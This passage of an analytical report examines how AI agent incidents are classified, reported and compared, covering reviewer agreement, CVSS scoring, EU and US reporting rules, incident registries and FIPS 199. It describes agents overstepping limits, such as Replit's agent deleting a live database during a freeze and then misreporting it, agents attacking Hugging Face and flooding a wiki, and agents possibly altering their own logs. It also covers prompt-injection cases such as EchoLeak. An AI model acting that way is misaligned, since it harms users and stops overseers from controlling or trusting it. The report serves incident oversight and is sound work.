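- **Facts that nobody can establish.** Logs may be incomplete or lost. A claim about cause also says what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can observe.

These ambiguities affect the labels as well as the number of entries, because reviewers using the same categories may apply them to different stretches of events. A reviewer who starts the Hugging Face case with the agents' first unsanctioned messages in May would probably list communication between agents as a cause. Another who starts with the intrusion on July 11 might list only the faulty isolation of the test environment.

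GMF's annotators keep excerpts from the reports and write down their reasons for each label. A later reviewer can then find out whether two annotators who disagreed relied on different evidence or read the same evidence differently.

### Classification by language models

A language model can apply the same instructions to every incident, but its ratings can still differ from a person's. Mylius checked a sample of his tool's work in 2025 and estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human reviewer's on a five-level scale. Differences were more common for qualitative types of harm than for those measured in numbers, and some of the largest came from sparse or inconsistent reports.

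The MIT AI Risk Repository team later compared eight models' labels with those its two human reviewers had agreed on after discussion. Several models did at least as well as the human baseline on severity, on causes and on the seven broad risk domains. They did much worse on the EU risk levels, where four of the eight had a negative kappa. After the team added five clarifications to the instructions, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached the baseline on all five classifications.

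This result is encouraging, but the comparison favours the models. The team scored each model against the two people's joint answer, while the baseline is how often those two people agreed with each other. Two reviewers who each make occasional, unrelated mistakes will usually agree with the correct answer more often than with each other, so a model could reach the baseline and still be less accurate than either person. The team also tested the clarifications on the same 10 incidents it used to write them, and plans to set aside other human-reviewed cases for later checks.

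A model doesn't always give the same incident the same label either. When the team ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 gave consistent labels 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 only 69%. Tracking trends requires consistent labels, but a model can also give the same wrong label every time.

Disagreement between models can help people decide which cases to check. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three models independently sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 categories or marked them as out of scope. The analysis puts incidents the models could not agree on in a separate tier for ambiguous cases. A person could check those first, but three models with similar training might also agree on a wrong label.

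### Scores for software vulnerabilities

Security teams have much more experience with shared ratings. To calculate a CVSS base score, an assessor chooses values for eight metrics and puts them into a formula. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS for an average of 6.5 years. Each rated four of eight security problems. The researchers concentrated on three metrics that experienced users had found troublesome, so the results probably overstate how inconsistent CVSS ratings are overall.

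Participants disagreed about stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code on a web page and the code runs when someone visits. The official examples say that this requires user interaction because the victim has to open the page, but only 58% of participants chose that answer. Another metric, Scope, records whether an attack affects resources beyond the vulnerable component's security scope. Participants split about 60 to 40 on it for every vulnerability the researchers examined.

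Nine months later, 59 participants rated two of the same vulnerabilities again. Of them, 68% changed the severity level of at least one, and 43% of all the repeated ratings changed level. The descriptions were the same both times, so new information about the vulnerabilities can't easily explain the changes.

In an earlier study summarised by Wunder and colleagues, Holm and Afridi compared participants' ratings under an older version of CVSS with those in the US National Vulnerability Database. The severity differed in 38% of cases. Most of the vulnerabilities were chosen at random, so the inconsistency isn't limited to a few hard examples.

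Wunder and colleagues did not find that accuracy rose with years of work, although an earlier study by Allodi and colleagues did. People who consulted the official documents while rating did better, but about 30% had never read them. When asked what the Availability metric measures, 112 of the 196 wrongly included the availability of data. All the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in correct answers, so the researchers concluded that the problem was more with CVSS and its documentation than with the people using it.

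Some assessors also choose metric values to reach a score they already have in mind. One participant described picking an arbitrary value for a metric to force a low score, because answering honestly gave a result that seemed too high. A formula can't prevent this, and its precise-looking output makes it harder to notice.

The studies of CVSS and of AI incidents also use different statistics. Wunder and colleagues report Finn's coefficient, which accounts for how far apart the chosen values are. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% chose "network" and 30% "local", and the coefficient was 0.33. For a man-in-the-middle attack, about 60% chose "network" and nearly 30% "adjacent", but the coefficient was higher, at 0.75, because "adjacent" is the next value after "network". Publishing the split of answers alongside the coefficient would prevent some confusion.

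Most participants still considered CVSS useful, even though 85% thought it inconsistent. That is reasonable, because a rough scale can help a team find the worst problems in a long list. It is much less suitable for a legal duty that begins at a particular severity level, because two honest assessors could disagree about whether a company had broken the law.

### Which disagreements better definitions can cure

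Better definitions can reduce disagreement that comes from vague categories. For example, a few worked cases would show reviewers what the US agencies mean by "significant" uninstructed actions. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, suggest stating who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count and over what period. In their example about chatbots and self-harm, they count conversations in which a system encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. Some of the matching incidents were safety tests that had elicited such responses. An analyst who wanted only real users' conversations could narrow the definition to exclude these tests.

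The guidance also has to be where people will use it. CVSS already had an official answer for stored cross-site scripting, but its guidance is spread across three documents. Wunder and colleagues recommend putting more of it in the online calculator, which 77% of their participants used.

Better definitions can't make up for missing facts. In CSET's older classification of 100 incidents, annotators marked 44 as "unclear/unknown" when asked whether harm had occurred or only nearly occurred. Similarly, no definition would let an annotator determine whether an attacker had used EchoLeak to take a customer's data. A rule for missing facts can raise agreement without improving the record. Under MIT's rule that unreported harm is Negligible, two reviewers could agree on that label even if a loss had occurred that neither knew about. "Unknown" would be a better label, but only a fuller report would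 supply the missing facts.

The hardest disagreements remain even when the facts are available and the categories are clear. Two people with complete logs of the Replit case could still disagree about whether the main cause was the agent's disregard of the freeze or its access to the live database. A scheme can avoid some of these disputes by letting reviewers record both causes. A rule that access always takes priority would also make reviewers agree more often, but only because whoever wrote the rule had already decided the question.

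Discussion can help tell these sources of disagreement apart. MIT's two reviewers settled all their differences, which suggests that many were oversights or different readings of the instructions, though one reviewer may sometimes have deferred to the other. A short note on why each label changed would show which of these happened and whether the definition needed revising.

### Inferring intent from an agent's explanation

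Intent is particularly hard to label consistently because schemes differ on whose intentions count. In CSET's older taxonomy, as the AI Incident Database documents it, intent depends on what the people responsible for the system expected. An event is "deliberate or expected" if the system acted more or less as at least one of them expected, and an "accident" if the harm came from unexpected behaviour. The Replit deletion would be an accident under this rule, whatever the agent wrote about it. Even with this fairly practical definition, annotators marked 24 of the 100 incidents "unclear".

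MIT's causal taxonomy, by contrast, can label an AI system's own action intentional, which can involve judging the system's aims. According to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, Mylius's tool generated these labels automatically. As Mylius described it in 2025, the tool rated severity from a structured list of harms, because commentary in the news reports had caused mistakes. But it assigned the causal labels earlier, from the full reports. If those reports repeat an agent's account of its motives, that account could influence the label.

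An agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The model generates it in reply to a question, often after the user has made their suspicion clear. If a user asks why the agent panicked, the model is likely to give an answer about panic, whether or not anything like panic affected the earlier action. The explanation may also be wrong about facts that are much easier to check than a motive, as in the Replit case.

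Good agreement between reviewers would not show that the record is correct. If both read that the agent had "panicked" and accepted that description, kappa would be perfect whether or not the description was accurate.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, because nobody has yet asked the model to explain the result. That reasoning may still be incomplete or hard to interpret, as AISI found with its most active agent.

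For most purposes, a reviewer can replace the question about intent with questions they can answer from the logs, such as whether the agent had received the prohibition before it acted, whether it continued after someone told it to stop, and whether it altered or deleted records of its actions. Two people with the same logs should usually agree on the answers. They could also quote the agent's own explanation in the report, along with the question that prompted it, but fill in the cause field from the evidence instead.

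## What reports contain, and what can be compared across platforms

A reviewer can tell whether an agent had received a prohibition before it acted only if someone kept the logs and included the relevant part in a report. The OECD's common format for AI incidents has no field for this information. It has 29 fields, and the seven mandatory ones don't include the name of the AI system.

### The existing formats

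Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible fields from four existing resources, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD portal for product recalls. They kept 10 that appeared in at least three of the four resources and 19 others that they considered essential. The mandatory fields are:

- a title
- a description
- how the AI system relates to the incident, for example as a direct cause or a contributing factor
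- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

A reporter may also give the date, the system's name and version, its maximum level of autonomy, any interaction between AI systems, and steps to reproduce the incident. There is no field for an agent's tools, permissions or memory, though a reporter could mention them in the description.

The short mandatory list makes sense because anyone can use the format, including people who saw only the result. A customer whose files have disappeared may not know which version of the agent deleted them, and requiring that information could stop the customer from reporting at all. But a developer with full logs could leave such fields blank too. Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more fields mandatory, which would make sense for reports from developers.

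The OECD's incident monitor collects cases from news reports, and its records can omit details needed to compare incidents. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) covers deletions that several developers reported. Its AI-generated summary names the model but not the products in which the developers were running it or the permissions they had given it, so a reader can't tell how closely these deletions resemble the Replit case.

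CSET has proposed that mandatory reports include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the technical data include system cards and model cards, in which developers describe their products. These documents can show what a developer released, but not what an agent did during a particular run. CSET also recommends an independent agency to investigate facts that aren't apparent at the time of the report. Such an agency would be useful for agent incidents because several companies may each hold part of the logs.

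The European Commission's draft templates identify a product by its number in an EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software version. They include open-ended questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and the reporter can leave the definitive cause for a final report. They also have separate fields for an incident's start, end and detection. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end" could be when someone fixed the system or when the harm stopped. In the Replit case, it could be when the deletion ended or when Lemkin got his data back.

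### Who reports, to whom and how soon

| Scheme | Who reports | What they report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
| EU code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The AI Office and national authorities |
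| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | California Office of Emergency Services |
| US practices of October 2026 (voluntary) | Mainly organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Control incidents and near misses | NIST and the NSA |

Under Article 73, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A developer can fall under several schemes. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both SB 53 and the EU code.

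Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026. However, Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including rules on logging. These requirements now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on August 2, 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. A provider might therefore have to report an incident before the Act requires it to keep the logs that would explain the incident. The practical effect of the reporting duty is unclear until the other requirements apply.

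Even then, the logging rules won't guarantee a useful record of what an agent did. They require providers to keep logs for at least six months but don't specify fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegated tasks. Six months may also be too short if an attacker gradually plants information in an agent's memory and nobody notices until later.

The legal duties also do not cover many events involving agents, because they depend mostly on serious harm. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that weaknesses such as EchoLeak fall outside Article 73 unless they lead to such harm. A company could therefore learn that a stranger's email can control its agent and have no duty under Article 73 to report it.

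The US practices cover more events but are voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten practices, the last three of which are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend publishing details, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". They also recommend preserving model weights and the agents' environments as far as an investigation requires.

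NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, a November 2026 bulletin, still listed evidence collection and information sharing as future work. MeriTalk reported that NIST may also revise its log management guidance to cover the origin of data and forensic evidence. Until it does, two developers could follow the October practices and still send NIST quite different facts.

### What 23 experts want a report to contain

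Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to list the information that a report on an agent's security incident needs. Their list has 17 elements in three groups:

- **What the agent did:** its messages with the user, its reasoning, the origin of outside data, everything it read or wrote, the autonomy its design allowed, and the autonomy it actually exercised.
- **What it could do:** the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts, the tools available to it, the tools it used, its actions on the operating system, its identity, the chain of people or agents that delegated the task, and the authentication tokens involved.
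- **How its parts worked together:** the planned arrangement of agents, the agents that actually took part, the protocols that coordinated them, and the messages between them.

Several elements of a report distinguish what an agent could do from what it did. In the Replit case, a list of available tools would show that the agent could alter the live database, and a record of tool use would show the command that deleted it. An investigator needs the list to decide whether Replit should have restricted the agent's access, and the record to work out what the agent got wrong.

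Reports need two entries for autonomy for a similar reason. The OECD's optional field records only the agent's maximum level of autonomy, but a person may have approved the harmful step even if the agent could work alone. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes code that exposes private data, after which a human approves and deploys the code.

The experts' list includes the content of the agent's memory because the agent may change it after the incident. A version number is enough for a fixed document, but investigators need a full copy of anything the agent can rewrite. Some of the context, meaning all the text available to the model at a given moment, may also exist only while the agent is running, so a developer has to start recording before anything goes wrong.

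Investigators need different information in different cases. For EchoLeak, they would need to know where the malicious instructions came from. In the Hugging Face case, they can learn from the messages between agents how so many of them came to join the attack. In AISI's tests, one agent left notes that later agents found, so the record of a single run wouldn't be enough to explain all of the behaviour in that run.

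The list is based on expert opinion, and nobody has tested whether investigators who have all 17 elements reach better conclusions. It focuses on attacks against agents, though Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that much of it would apply to other failures. They don't settle which elements should be mandatory, or how much activity before and after an incident to record. A complete record of a case like the Hugging Face attack could be enormous.

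### Privacy and security objections

An agent's messages and memory can contain a user's private correspondence, business secrets or medical information. EU data protection law limits the collection of personal data to what is necessary, which conflicts with recording everything in case it is useful later. Removing names may not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover identities from anonymised data.

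A reporting system can also create new opportunities for attackers. Pustozerova and colleagues describe several:

- An attacker could target a company that has to report incidents, in order to make it reveal confidential information.
- Someone who knows the reporting format could design an attack that leaves no trace in its fields.
- A compromised agent could alter its own logs.
- If a regulator uses agents to read reports, an attacker could exploit weaknesses in those agents to make them reveal confidential information.

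Published totals and averages can still reveal what a single company reported. Suppose a regulator publishes the average loss for a category once it has ten reports. A company that files nine invented reports knows nine of the ten losses and can calculate the tenth, which may belong to a competitor.

These are good reasons to limit what a report reveals, but they don't justify keeping poor logs. A company can keep a detailed record and give different parts of it to investigators, courts and the public. For example, an investigator may need to know which authentication token an agent used, but a report that contained a working token would give every reader the agent's access.

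For public reports, Pustozerova and colleagues suggest using fixed categories instead of narrative text, with each category broad enough to cover many incidents. This protects privacy but can lose the order of events. A sequence of broad categories, such as "read outside content, called a tool, deleted data", might be a good compromise because it reveals little about the user but still shows how the failure developed.

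The risk that agents will alter their logs has a more practical remedy. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar recommends relying on records made by the system the agent acted on, and storing them where the agent can't reach them. In the Replit case, this would mean checking the database's own log instead of asking the agent what it did.

### What published reports leave out

Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company that focuses on AI, has compiled a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the incidents took place between July 2025 and September 2026. Manifold found that:

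- The median time from the first action in an incident to its disclosure was 70 days.
- Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of incidents, or about 14.
- They gave the exact model and version in only 12%, or about seven.

Manifold, which produced this count, is a vendor with a commercial interest in showing that agents are risky and poorly documented. The choice of incidents also affects the figures. But the low figure for model versions is plausible, because even detailed reports can omit the version. OpenAI says an internal research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and describes it only as "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol". An outsider couldn't tell from that description whether the same model had caused another incident.

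The 70-day median needs more caution because it combines the time a company took to notice an incident with the time it took to disclose it. In one case in the TechRadar article, all the delay came from detection, because nobody noticed for 72 days that one of Anthropic's models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police. The article also reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, but doesn't give the date the company discovered it. A company that searches its old logs and publishes what it finds could look slower than one that never searches.

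Some incidents become public only because outsiders find them. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers could reconstruct deleted pages because the wiki had kept its edit history, and they might have found nothing on a site without one.

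The wiki episode doesn't clearly fit any category in the EU code because it involved no security incident or measurable harm (TNW, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover such events either.

OpenAI responded by announcing that it planned to publish, within weeks, a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment found during training, evaluation and deployment. Outsiders could compare OpenAI's incidents with one another if its disclosures all use the same fields, and with other companies' incidents only if those companies use the same fields too.

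Wang and colleagues wanted to compare agents by whether they needed approval, kept running in the background or could act on many systems. Reports rarely included this information consistently, so the researchers could sort incidents only into low and high autonomy.

### How little two databases overlap

In a small comparison, Wang and colleagues found little overlap between two public incident databases. They looked at records with "agent" in the title, 20 in the AIAAIC Repository and 16 in the AI Incident Database. Six events appeared in both databases, which is 20% of the 30 different events the records described (20 + 16 − 6).

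A researcher who used only the AI Incident Database would have missed 14 of those events, and one who used only AIAAIC would have missed 10. The true overlap may be higher, because the databases can give the same event different titles, and only one of them may contain the word "agent". Still, a difference between the databases' totals could easily come from differences in what each one collected.

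The overlap suggests that about 23 events are missing from both databases, and the real number is probably higher. The estimate uses a method similar to one ecologists use for animal populations, in which they catch animals twice and count how many they catch both times. Here it gives a total of 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or about 53 events, including the 23 missing ones. The method assumes that appearing in one database doesn't make an event more likely to appear in the other. But both databases rely heavily on news reports, so a widely reported event is likely to be in both and an unreported one in neither. The number of additional missing events can't be calculated from the overlap.

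### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues designed their registry to make records of agent failures more comparable. It contains 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to September 5, 2026. They searched 17 kinds of sources, including incident databases, security advisories, academic papers and court records, found 602 candidates, and merged 115 duplicates. Every record must have a source they could retrieve and an exact quotation that supports it. They keep another 52 leads that lacked such a source in a separate file and exclude them from all results.

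The registry answers three questions about each event separately:

- **Causal role:** did the agent act, was the AI system the target, did a person act on its output, or did someone only elicit a response from it?
- **Disclosure route:** did the case come to light as an attack or attempt in the wild, a safety failure without an adversary, a responsibly disclosed vulnerability, or a research demonstration?
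- **Outcome:** did a real party suffer harm?

The answers are independent, since an attack in the wild can fail and a researcher's demonstration can accidentally harm someone. In one demonstration, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who hadn't consented, so Kumar and colleagues recorded it as realised harm.

They also have explicit rules for counting. Several reports of one event become one record, and so does an attack campaign with many victims. A vulnerability and a later campaign that exploits it get separate records only if the campaign has its own source and raises its own question about harm. EchoLeak could therefore have one record for the flaw and one for a later campaign, no matter how many companies the campaign affected.

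Each record has a permanent number, much like a CVE number. Anyone can propose a new source through the live version, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*.

### Why 24% is not a failure rate

In the registry's main group, 81 of 336 records involve realised harm, or 24%. This group includes only generative AI systems in which the agent acted. A reader could easily take the figure to mean that agents cause harm in a quarter of incidents, but it depends mostly on how the cases came to light. Adding up the detailed figures that Kumar and colleagues provide gives the following breakdown:

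| How the case came to light | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 56 | 44 (79%) |
| Safety failure without an adversary | 38 | 34 (89%) |
| Responsible disclosure | 164 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 336 | 81 (24%) |

Nearly all the harm is in the 94 records from the first two rows. The other 242 mostly describe what an attacker could do, and the 24% figure combines both groups. If researchers had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations with the same rate of harm, that figure would have fallen to about 15% (84 of 578), even though agents in real use would have harmed users just as much.

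A few prolific publishers therefore have a large effect on the share of records with realised harm. One independent research site is the main source for 75 records, none with realised harm, and leaving it out raises the share from 24% to 31%. Without the ten largest sources, the share is 40% (67 of 166). The 40% figure isn't a corrected estimate, because there is no reason to think the smaller sources are more representative.

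The usual 95% confidence interval for the main figure is 20% to 29%, but it treats every record as independent. When Kumar and colleagues accounted for similarities between records from the same website, the interval widened to 15% to 38%. Both intervals describe only uncertainty within the collection and don't account for events that nobody disclosed.

The same problem affects comparisons between types of agent. In the main group, the share with realised harm is 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous agents. This difference does not by itself show that autonomy is dangerous, because only seven of the 83 assistant records came from attacks in the wild or safety failures, compared with 33 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents.

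Kumar and colleagues also calculated the shares across the full catalogue as if every group had the same mix of disclosure routes. This removed most of the difference between the groups, giving 42% for assistants, 41% for agents that need approval, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones. Autonomy may still make agents more dangerous, but these records aren't enough to show it, particularly because some of the groups behind the adjusted figures contain only one or two cases.

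The registry has other limits. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choice, so there is no measure of how often independent reviewers would agree. The search was in English. The researchers acknowledge a conflict of interest, because their employer sells agent-security products. A planned correction process independent of the employer wasn't yet operating in September.

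Some of the most useful facts are also missing from the sources. The tools available to the agent are unknown in all 487 records, and 390 contain nothing about whether a safeguard worked. The registry has fields for much of what the experts want to know, but they can't be filled in unless companies publish the information.

### Comparing real failures with a test suite

The registry is more useful for checking what tests cover. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of tests for indirect prompt injection. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases, one for each combination of 62 attacks and 17 tools that a user might give an agent. In each case, the attacker's instructions are in a tool's response to the agent.

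They matched these cases to the 12 types of system that an incident in the registry can involve, and concluded that InjecAgent covers three: office assistants (434 cases), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186). The matching requires some judgement because all the tests run in the same generic software.

The more important gap is that every InjecAgent case includes an attacker, because InjecAgent is designed to test prompt injection. The registry contains 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them caused actual harm. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a database during a freeze, and an agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still do the same. A test for accidental failures would vary the task, the agent's permissions or the state of the system, without adding hostile instructions.

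This comparison works even though the registry isn't a representative sample. To show that a test suite omits a known kind of failure, researchers only need reliable examples of that failure. They don't need to know how common it is. However, the number of records doesn't show which tests a developer should write first.

### Which comparisons fail, and why

| Question | What is missing | Would shared categories be enough? |
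|---|---|---|
| Does a test suite include the kinds of failure seen in real use? | Common categories | Yes |
| Did failures on two platforms happen in the same way? | Common categories and facts about tools, permissions and the order of events | Only if reports contain the facts |
| Was one incident worse than another? | A common severity scale and facts about harm and recovery | Only if reports contain the facts |
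| Do approval steps prevent harm? | Cases in which the safeguards worked | No |
| Which platform's agents fail more often? | Numbers of runs, and similar detection and disclosure | No |
| Are failures becoming more common? | The same information for each year | No |

Shared definitions would make it easier to compare mechanisms, especially if each report also included a basic sequence of events.

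Rates need a denominator, such as the number of runs or hours of use. Suppose Platform A reports 10 unwanted deletions and Platform B reports two. If agents completed a million runs on A and 50,000 on B, the rates are 10 per million and 40 per million, so B is worse despite having fewer incidents. Without the number of runs on each platform, readers can't tell which is safer, even if both platforms classify their incidents perfectly.

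Even with denominators, failure rates would not be comparable if one platform noticed or disclosed a larger share of its failures. If Platform A reported every deletion it detected, but detected only half of them in June and all of them in July, its record would seem to get worse when its monitoring improved. Detection also depends on people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A platform that makes it easy for customers to report problems may therefore appear less reliable than one that doesn't.

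Safeguards are hard to compare because successful ones rarely produce a public report. If an approval step stops 99 deletions and misses one, the registry will probably contain only the one it missed. A reader could conclude that approval steps don't work. Reports of near misses would help, but companies would also have to record how often people approved or rejected an agent's actions.

If incident records show that an attack has worked on another platform, a security team has good reason to test for it on its own. But the records can't show how likely the attack is to succeed on the team's platform, where the agents may have different tools and permissions. The platform may also be vulnerable to attacks that aren't in the records, because nobody may have looked for them or disclosed them.

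Controlled tests avoid some of these problems because the testers, like AISI, know how many times they ran each agent. Testers could compare two platforms by giving their agents the same tasks and permissions and examining every run in the same way. The resulting failure rates would apply only to those tasks and conditions, but they could be compared across platforms, unlike public incident counts.

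## Shared categories in computer security

Before 1999, two security scanners could report the same software flaw under different names, and a customer who used both could not easily tell whether the scanners had found one flaw or two. Computer security has since developed shared names for flaws, severity scores and a vocabulary for attacks. It has had less success with incidents, and most agent failures are more like incidents than software flaws.

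### How the US government rates its systems

Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) are technical rules for the US government's computer systems. NIST writes them and the Secretary of Commerce approves them. Federal agencies must follow FIPS 199 and FIPS 200, including for systems that contractors run on their behalf. Neither standard applies to classified information or national security systems. State governments and operators of critical infrastructure may choose to use both.

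FIPS 199 is NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). It covers three ways in which security can fail:

- Loss of confidentiality: someone discloses information without authorisation.
- Loss of integrity: someone alters or destroys information without authorisation.
- Loss of availability: people can't reach or use information or a system.

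For each of these, the agency rates the potential impact:

- Low: a limited effect, such as minor financial loss. The organisation can still do its main work, but noticeably less well.
- Moderate: a serious effect, such as significant financial loss, or significant harm to people that doesn't involve death or life-threatening injury.
- High: a severe or catastrophic effect, such as major financial loss, deaths, or an organisation that can no longer perform one of its main functions.

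The agency rates each type of information separately, then gives the system the highest of those ratings for each kind of loss. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system holds sensor data and routine administrative records. The sensor data don't need to be secret, but wrong or missing readings could be catastrophic. The system therefore starts at low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability, but the managers raise confidentiality to moderate because an intruder might learn how the system itself works.

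FIPS 200, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), takes the highest of the three ratings as the system's overall level. That level determines which of three sets of security controls the agency must start from. NIST uses the highest rating because the three kinds of loss depend on one another. For example, someone who steals a password can use it to alter records or lock out their owner.

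Because this rule uses the highest rating, it gives the same level to a system with one high rating and a system with three.

### An agent that handles a company's email

Suppose a company applies FIPS 199 to an agent that reads and sends email for its staff. The ratings below are illustrative, and another company might reasonably choose different ones.

| Information in the mailbox | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
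|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting arrangements | Low | Low | Low |
| Customer contracts and contact details | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Payment instructions | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| **The whole system** | **Moderate** | **High** | **Moderate** |

Payment instructions have a high rating for integrity because someone could divert a very large payment by changing an account number. That one rating makes the whole system high-impact under FIPS 200.

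If the company moved payment instructions to a mailbox that the agent couldn't open, the system's ratings would become moderate, moderate and low, and its overall level would fall to moderate. Rating the system is useful even before anyone chooses security controls, because it shows which access creates most of the danger.

### What the rating leaves out

The mailbox would get the same rating if the agent could only draft messages for a person to approve, or if there were no agent. In a footnote to FIPS 199, NIST acknowledges that running programs also need protection and could have their own ratings. It left those ratings out "in the interest of simplification", assuming that the ratings for information would already reflect the worst case.

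That was a reasonable assumption for the email software of 2004, but an agent can do harm that depends little on how sensitive its information is. An agent that could see only meeting arrangements might still accept a bad contract or send thousands of abusive messages to strangers, even if the company's information remained secret, accurate and available.

FIPS 199 only partly covers harm to third parties. It covers effects on the organisation and on individuals, so a leak of customers' medical records would count. It also tells agencies to consider the national interest, but it doesn't mention effects on other organisations. If OpenAI had used FIPS 199 to rate its ExploitGym test environment, it could have considered only its own potential losses and overlooked harm to Hugging Face.

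FIPS 199 also rates a system in advance, so the rating is the same whether an agent later deletes one message or all of them. A moderate rating for the Replit database would have indicated that its loss could be serious, but not how much data the agent deleted or whether Lemkin got it back.

The affected system's FIPS 199 rating could still be a useful field in an incident report. "An agent deleted a database" could mean the loss of some test data or of a hospital's patient records, and the rating would help a reader tell them apart.

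NIST lists no revision of FIPS 199 since February 2004. The standard has probably lasted because its categories don't refer to any particular technology. That also explains why they don't cover an agent's independence.

### Levels that a laboratory can check

FIPS 140 sets four security levels for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. NIST issued the first version in 1994 and the current one, FIPS 140-3, in 2019. Level 1 sets basic requirements. At Level 2, a physical module must show signs if someone has tampered with it, and the higher levels require stronger protection against tampering.

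A manufacturer has an accredited laboratory test its module, and NIST and its Canadian partner agency review the results and issue a certificate if the module passes. Under FIPS 199, by contrast, the organisation responsible for a system chooses the rating. A laboratory couldn't confirm that rating by testing the system, because whether a loss would be "serious" depends on what the organisation does.

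Testers could check some facts about an agent in a laboratory, such as whether it can delete live data without a person's approval. The harm from such a deletion would still depend on the customer's data and backups.

A FIPS 140 certificate applies to a specific version of a cryptographic module, and testing and review can take many months. An agent's model, instructions and tools may change much faster, so a certificate for the whole agent could be out of date by the time it was issued. Certifying the parts that change slowly, such as the software that enforces permissions, would be more practical.

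### Names, types and scores for software flaws

Three separate schemes describe software flaws:

- Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly known flaw a number. CPO Magazine's *CVE Program Gets Stay of Execution With Last-Minute Contract Extension for MITRE* (2025) dates it to 1999. MITRE runs it with federal money.
- Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) gives the type of mistake behind a flaw, such as a failure to check input. MITRE introduced it in 2006.
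- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. A council that advised the US president on infrastructure commissioned it and released it in 2005. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, has maintained it since then.

EchoLeak, for example, has the number CVE-2025-32711. Its type is a form of injection, and Microsoft gave it a CVSS score of 9.3.

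Separate schemes for naming flaws and scoring their severity make the scores easier to dispute and revise. A security team can disagree with the 9.3 score without causing confusion about which flaw it means. FIRST has revised CVSS several times, most recently with version 4.0 in 2023, while CVE numbers from 1999 still refer to the same flaws. If severity had been part of a flaw's name, the name would have had to change whenever the scoring did.

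CVE numbers were useful as soon as a few organisations shared them, because a software company could announce a fix under the same number that appeared in scanner results and government warnings. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) notes that CISA regularly uses these numbers in its alerts.

MITRE also let other organisations assign numbers, including software companies that handle flaws in their own products. There were 453 of these CVE Numbering Authorities in 2025, according to *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*. Hartman was then a senior official at CISA, which sponsors the programme.

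CVSS spread partly because NIST did much of the scoring. NIST's National Vulnerability Database added scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries, and security teams rely on both to decide what to repair first, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The payment card industry also made CVSS part of its security rules. A merchant generally fails a required scan if it finds a flaw with a score of 4.0 or more.

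### Describing incidents and attackers

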